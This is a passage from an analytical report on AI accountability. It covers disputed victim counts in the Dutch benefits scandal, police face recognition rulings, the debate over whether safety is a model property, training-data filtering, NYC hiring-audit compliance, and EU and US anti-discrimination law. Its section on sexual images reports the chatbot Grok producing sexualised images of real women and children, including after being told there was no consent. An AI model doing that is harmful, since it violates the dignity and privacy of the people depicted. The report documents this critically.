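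Accounts of the scandal also disagree about the number of victims. Frimpong gives 26,000 families, while others give 35,000 parents. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on compensation, gives 43,753 parents at the end of 2025, out of 69,577 who had applied. The figures differ partly because some are for families and others for parents, and partly because of timing. The official total rose by 3,411 during 2025, so the 35,000 figure probably comes from an earlier stage of the same count. The total also depends on how thoroughly officials assess applications. About 14,740 of the 43,753 parents did not qualify at a first check and were recognised only after a fuller assessment, which included their own account of what had happened.

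Even the latest figure is disputed. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, calls this incorrect. Part of the dispute concerns parents who lost their benefit because they supposedly never answered the authority's letters. The ministry says its postal records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how a parent replied, and it refuses to reassess everyone to find out. Two inquiries and a compensation scheme, which has awarded an average of about €40,400 per victim, have not produced an agreed number of victims. None of these totals separates the parents whom the risk model selected from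 those whom officials identified in other ways.

### Face recognition that finds the right person

Police use face recognition to compare a picture of an unknown person with a database, or to search a crowd for people on a watchlist. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after a false match with an image from a shop's camera. A month earlier, NIST had published tests of 189 algorithms. Many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for some demographic groups than for others, though the most accurate algorithms tended to have smaller gaps. A better model makes such an arrest less likely, and so does a rule that police must have other evidence.

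One of the main objections to police face recognition applies even when it identifies the right person. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police identified him from pictures on social media and arrested him in the metro a few days later, and a court fined him for failing to give notice of a demonstration. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used face recognition and ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression. The police had identified him correctly, so a less accurate system would have protected him better, and equal error rates across groups would have made no difference.

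In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. The force had not done enough to check whether its software was biased by race or sex, which better testing could fix. But the rules also left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, and retraining the software would not fix that.

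### Sexual images of real people

In the cases so far, organisations used systems for their own official purposes. Other harm comes from deliberate misuse, such as making sexual images of real people without their consent. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes of children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok often produced the images and posted them publicly.

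X first restricted image generation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers. That made users easier to identify, but it did not stop those who paid. After regulators in several countries intervened, the company said it would block Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Reuters reporters later found that Grok still produced some sexualised images, even when they told it the person had not consented.

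A stricter model or filter would have prevented much of this harm, because the photograph and the request together made the purpose fairly obvious. The abuse was also unusually easy to see because the posts were public. Images that people make privately with other tools rarely come to light unless someone shares them, so the Grok episode is little guide to how common the practice is or how many users switched to other tools.

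An EU ban on AI "nudification" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission. The ban is too recent for there to be any evidence of whether it works.

### The argument that safety is not a property of a model

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that developers cannot solve the problem of misuse by improving models. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

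1. Whether an output does harm usually depends on what someone does with it. A phishing email may look like an ordinary message about a deadline, because the malicious part is the web page or the attachment.
2. The model does not see that context, and an attacker has no reason to reveal it.
3. The model therefore cannot tell the harmful request from an innocent one. It has to fulfil both or refuse both.
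4. For most useful abilities, refusing both costs too much. A model that could never help with phishing could not write emails.
5. Defences against misuse must therefore lie mainly outside the model, at the point where the attacker uses the output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

This argument holds even when attackers break no safeguards, which makes it stronger than the familiar complaint that users can trick chatbots into ignoring their rules. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories for someone who then presented them in a misleading way. Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias. The health-care case supports this, since changing the model's target greatly reduced the disparity.

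They also allow exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model needs no further context to refuse. They first put intimate images of adults in the same category, then corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person pictured has consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nudes, because the loss to legitimate users is small compared with the harm.

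This concession moves the dispute to the fourth premise. Refusing a whole class of requests makes sense when

q × H > (1 − q) × B

where q is the share of these requests that are harmful, H is the average harm from fulfilling a harmful one, and B is the average benefit of fulfilling a legitimate one. If one email request in 10,000 is for phishing, refusal pays only if a phishing email does about 10,000 times as much harm as an ordinary email does good. If half the requests to undress someone in a photograph lack consent, it pays as soon as the harm of one such image exceeds the benefit of a legitimate one. These shares are invented, but the comparison explains why the same ignorance of context can justify refusal in one case and not in the other.

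H should include only the harm that refusal would prevent, which is little if an attacker can easily get the same help elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor call this additional harm marginal risk. In earlier work with others, they judged the marginal risk from openly released models to be low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically, but substantial for intimate images made without consent.

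The second premise has also become weaker in some settings. When an AI agent writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords, the malicious part of the work is in its context. A careful criminal could still divide the work between several accounts or models, but that takes more effort and skill. The Reuters tests of Grok also showed that a system can have the relevant context and still produce the image. That failure is a fault in the safeguard, which a developer can fix, rather than a limit on the information available to a model.

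*AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to the essay, argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider work on models useless and say only that defences should be "primarily" elsewhere. Their position is convincing for phishing but not for child abuse images, because that harm begins when someone creates the image.

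### Limits that developers can build in

The best evidence for a built-in limit on misuse comes from leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out documents about biological threats. The models did much worse on questions about the removed subject and about as well as before on unrelated tests. They also withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material far better than models with safeguards added after training. This resistance is valuable because people who download a model can generally remove many of its safeguards.

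The method avoids Narayanan and Kapoor's third premise because it does not depend on guessing a user's intentions. A model that lacks the knowledge cannot pass it on to anyone. But O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that information is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, which also takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The experiment measured what models could answer and did not test whether anyone was less able to do harm.

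Filtering also works only where developers can separate dangerous knowledge from knowledge that everyone needs. They can remove specialised papers about pathogens, though this makes the model less useful to legitimate biologists, but phishing requires only the ability to write a convincing email. Images fall between these cases. A model trained without nude images should be worse at undressing people in photos, but also at medical illustration and life drawing. Removing only abusive pictures of children may not prevent a model from generating them, because it can combine what it has learned about children and about adult nudity.

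A company that runs a model on its own servers can also check the request, the uploaded photograph and the finished image, and block the result at any of these points. It can review an account's whole history too, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider much easier than judging each request as it arrives, because an analyst may have hundreds of requests to go on, and sometimes an actual attack as evidence of their purpose. The threat of losing an account or facing prosecution may also deter some people. But monitoring often catches misuse only after the image or email exists, and it requires the company to keep and inspect what all its users write, though the great majority have done nothing wrong. When the essay appeared, companies had published too little for outsiders to tell how well monitoring worked.

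## Surveys of research, audits and legal rules: what is measured and who checks

Outsiders can judge a safeguard only if somebody measures it and publishes the result. Surveys of research papers, audits and laws give some idea of how often this happens, though each covers only what the surveyors found.

### Which properties researchers study

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, searched 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for 13 terms that NIST associates with trustworthiness, such as "reliability", "privacy" and "bias". At least one term appeared in the title or abstract of 322,209 papers, or 14% (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023, *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI*).

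Policymakers and researchers do not always mean the same thing by these words. For each term, Probasco and colleagues checked the titles and abstracts of the 50 most cited papers from 2021. The papers usually used most terms as NIST defines them. But about half the "safety" papers discussed using AI to make something else safer, such as construction work, and about half the "security" papers applied AI to problems such as cybersecurity. Nearly two-thirds of the "bias" papers used the word in a technical sense, for example for constants that a neural network adds during its calculations, and only about a third dealt with racial or gender bias or ways to reduce it. If other papers resemble these, counting "bias" papers would overestimate the amount of research on discrimination about threefold.

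Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, avoided part of this problem by grouping papers that cite each other. They found 18 groups in which at least a quarter of the papers used one of the terms. Six of these groups were about adversarial attacks, one was about algorithmic fairness and one was about differential privacy. AI papers that mention reliability appeared in 15,103 groups, compared with 958 for fairness and 608 for accountability. Researchers across AI seem to report reliability routinely, while fairness is mostly a specialist subject. The data stop in 2021, before chatbots became popular.

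The priorities are different at AIES and FAccT, the two main conferences on AI ethics. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) found 241 articles from 2018 to 2025 that used the word "trustworthiness", and analysed the 43 that helped to explain or measure the concept. Transparency came up in 21, but reliability and safety in only three each. In 34 of the 43, the researchers did not explicitly verify or validate the property they discussed. Five of the other nine used surveys, which mainly record opinions. The sample leaves out any article that tests a fairness method without using the word "trustworthiness", so 34 out of 43 is not a failure rate for the conferences as a whole.

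*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers published between 2011 and 2023. Most concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and most assess a model or its output, which researchers can do without fieldwork. Few cover how the parts of a system interact, and many come with no guidance on what value is good enough.

### New York City's hiring law

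New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and is enforced by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. According to the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

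The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to fix anything, so they can keep using a tool that fails the four-fifths rule. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules leave open how auditors get access to the algorithm and how they should interpret their findings.

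In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested the law from an applicant's point of view. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers confirmed audits from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

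This doesn't mean that 95% broke the law, because software counts as an automated decision tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions, including a human's. Two employers can use identical software and reach different conclusions about whether the law applies, and neither has to disclose its conclusion. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or has no such software.

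Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. But employers choose what to publish, and a low ratio is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue them. Auditors told the researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. In a companion study, people in the industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Suppose 100 employers have audits and 40 of them get bad results. If 30 of the employers with good results publish their audits, but only two of those with bad results do, 94% of the published audits will show good results, compared with 60% of all audits.

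Another reason nearly everyone seems to pass is that single ratios are counted rather than whole audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting all the audits they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 audits they found, in 44 reports, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the results of Wright and colleagues, although the samples differ. Wright and colleagues had about 30 ratios per report, and if 2.3% of ratios are low and they occur at random, about half of such reports will contain at least one.

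Many of the audits could not have settled the question anyway. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* were selected, and *x* applicants are unknown, its true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Suppose an employer selected 50 of 100 applicants known to be Black and 55% of White applicants, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.91. If the race of another 40 applicants is unknown, the true ratio could be from 0.65 to 1.17, even with the White rate held fixed. Where audits disclosed the number of unknowns, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That case is unlikely because it assigns every unknown applicant to the same group. Dividing them between groups in the same proportions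 as the known applicants reduces the figure to 28%.

One type of audit used randomly generated scores instead of applicants' scores, so its results gave no information about the tool. Employers may also rely on data pooled from other companies and jobs, which hid the failing positions at pymetrics. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, because chance can easily produce a low ratio in such small groups. This mostly affects Indigenous applicants. Ferrara points out that in large groups, a fixed threshold can also miss disparities that are too consistent to be chance.

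No one has checked employers very thoroughly either. The city relies on complaints, and applicants rarely know what software has assessed them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York's State Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. A software vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, cites the Comptroller's findings that the city had received two complaints in two years and that its review of 32 companies had found one problem, where the state's auditors found at least 17. The department now has more money and staff and a more aggressive commissioner, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), but it is not yet clear how much of its effort will go into enforcing the hiring law.

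### Audits elsewhere

An audit can find a fault that no one is obliged to correct. In *AI auditing*, Birhane and colleagues (2024) compared the work of academics, regulators, journalists, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups. They concluded that only some audits lead to accountability, depending on the auditor's institutional position as well as the method.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia, or ten to fifteen on their strictest definition. They found no full audits from sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia or the Caribbean. For comparison, Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms.

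The paper comes from Eticas, an audit organisation that did much of the work counted in the paper and would benefit if funders required more audits. Its team may also have missed reports in local languages, but the gap is too wide for a few missed reports to explain.

Selective publication affects this count too. Eticas audited a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children for risk, and found that in practice it detected poverty. The client received the report in March 2020 and never released it. Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but could not get access. A count of published audits therefore misses some that were completed or attempted, and the missing ones may well be the most critical.

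Courts can sometimes obtain evidence that auditors cannot. In Buenos Aires, campaigners challenged a face-recognition system that was legally restricted to finding fugitives. In 2022 the court ordered technical examinations, which showed that officials had used the system to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. Testing the model's accuracy or fairness would not have revealed these searches.

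### Whether explanations help

Explanations could let people check decisions for themselves, but researchers rarely test them on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh et al., 2025) found 18,254 papers with words related to explainability or interpretability, of which only 128 (0.7%) included a study with human participants. Many papers that use these words do not propose a way of explaining anything, so this figure makes testing look rarer than it is. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta et al., 2023) examined just over 300 papers that did propose one, and found that about one in five had tested it with users, while a third offered only examples that looked convincing.

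People who want to contest a decision need help noticing when it is wrong, but existing tests of explanations are not very encouraging. In experiments reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Yurrita and colleagues (2023) addressed contesting decisions more directly in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They showed 267 people hypothetical loan decisions. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a right to appeal made the procedure seem fairer. However, the study measured only perceptions of a hypothetical case, not the outcomes of actual appeals. A bank could use the same findings to make rejected applicants more content with bad decisions.

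Disclosure did little for applicants in New York, where Wright and colleagues found no audit report with enough explanation to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. European law requires more. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a woman in Austria who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. This gives applicants a basis for contesting decisions, though it will help only those who ask and can afford to pursue the matter.

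### Metrics and equality law

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that EU equality law depends too much on context to be written into software as a rule. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Judges decide case by case whom to compare, how large the disadvantage must be and whether the justification is good enough. They have not set a general threshold like the four-fifths rule.

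An invented example shows why the choice of comparison matters:

| | Women accepted | Men accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| Job B | 16 of 20 | 64 of 80 |
| Both together | 32 of 100 | 68 of 100 |

Women are 32% of the people accepted and 68% of those rejected, which looks like discrimination. Within each job, however, men and women have the same chance of being accepted. Wachter and colleagues recommend a measure called conditional demographic disparity, which compares a group's share of the rejections with its share of the acceptances after dividing people by a relevant fact, here the job. The measure is zero in this example. But if the employer had steered women towards Job A, a court might refuse to divide the figures by job. Software can calculate the disparity both overall and within each job, but it cannot decide which figure is legally relevant.

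Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that lawyers too readily treat biased algorithms as indirect discrimination. If a model relies on something inseparable from a protected characteristic, it may discriminate directly, which EU law does not allow to be justified in most situations. Judges would then have less to weigh, though they would still have to decide what counts as inseparable. Weerts and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, think fairness metrics can be useful but warn against treating the law as a decision tree.

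The argument is convincing against any tool that claims to certify a system as lawful, but it doesn't rule out measurement. Wachter and colleagues themselves propose a measure to give courts consistent statistics. A metric can flag a hiring system for closer examination, which is all the four-fifths rule was meant to do.

### The EU AI Act and its standards

The AI Act imposes duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, welfare and policing. Providers must manage risks, keep records, enable human oversight and examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The systems must be suitably accurate and robust, including against adversarial examples. The Act does not set a maximum gap in error rates or a value of ε.

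These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). There is therefore no evidence yet of what they achieve.

The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards that will supply much of the detail. Once the European Commission accepts a standard and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the corresponding duties in the Act. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, and their lateness was one of the main reasons for the postponement. The draft standard prEN 18283 covers concepts, measures and requirements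 for managing bias in AI systems.

A standard of this kind can require providers to test for bias, document the results and justify their choice of metric. Prescribing one metric for hiring, lending and medicine would be more difficult, and probably unwise, because the metrics conflict with one another. The presumption of conformity applies only to the AI Act, so an employer whose software met every standard could still lose a discrimination case.

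The Act has some of the same weaknesses as New York's law. Most providers in the listed areas may assess their own systems without an outside auditor. A provider can also conclude that such a system is not high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. But the provider has to document that conclusion, and the exception doesn't apply if the system profiles people. Regulators can demand the document, which should make it easier than in New York to tell an exempt system from an unlawful one.

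### The US retreat from disparate impact

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. The employer can defend the practice as necessary for the business, and the worker can reply that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Bias metrics fit this part of the law best because it does not require proof of intent, which a model does not have.

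In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints about discrimination at work, then moved to close those that rested on disparate impact alone. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. It objected that they create liability for unequal effects regardless of likely intent. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* also reports the office's objection that the guidelines pressure employers to take race into account.

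Under the Office's reading, the law covers only practices that suggest "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a Courthouse News report (Knappenberger, 2026), describes three changes. Employers would need to show only that a practice is rational or helpful for a valid business purpose. Workers would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would serve the employer equally well. Aptitude tests would be presumed to be related to the job, and this presumption might well cover games like those of pymetrics.

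*DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* (Hill, 2026) reports that civil rights advocates fear discrimination will become harder to prove. The opposing concern has some basis, because some mitigation methods, such as separate thresholds, do treat people differently by race. But the Justice Department's opinion also weakens the case for milder steps, such as choosing the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models, which disadvantages nobody because of race.

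Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintended discrimination in hiring. These are probably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Vendors such as pymetrics built their bias checks around that rule, and New York's law relied partly on employers' fear of the EEOC to make published audits matter. Without that pressure, employers would risk less by publishing a bad audit, but they would also have less reason to buy better software.

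The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts. Congress wrote disparate impact into the employment statute in 1991, so workers can still sue, though they will usually have to find the evidence themselves. Some states are moving in the opposite direction. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes increasingly complex obligations for employers in California. Since October 2025, the state has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, and under its rules, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant evidence in a discrimination case.
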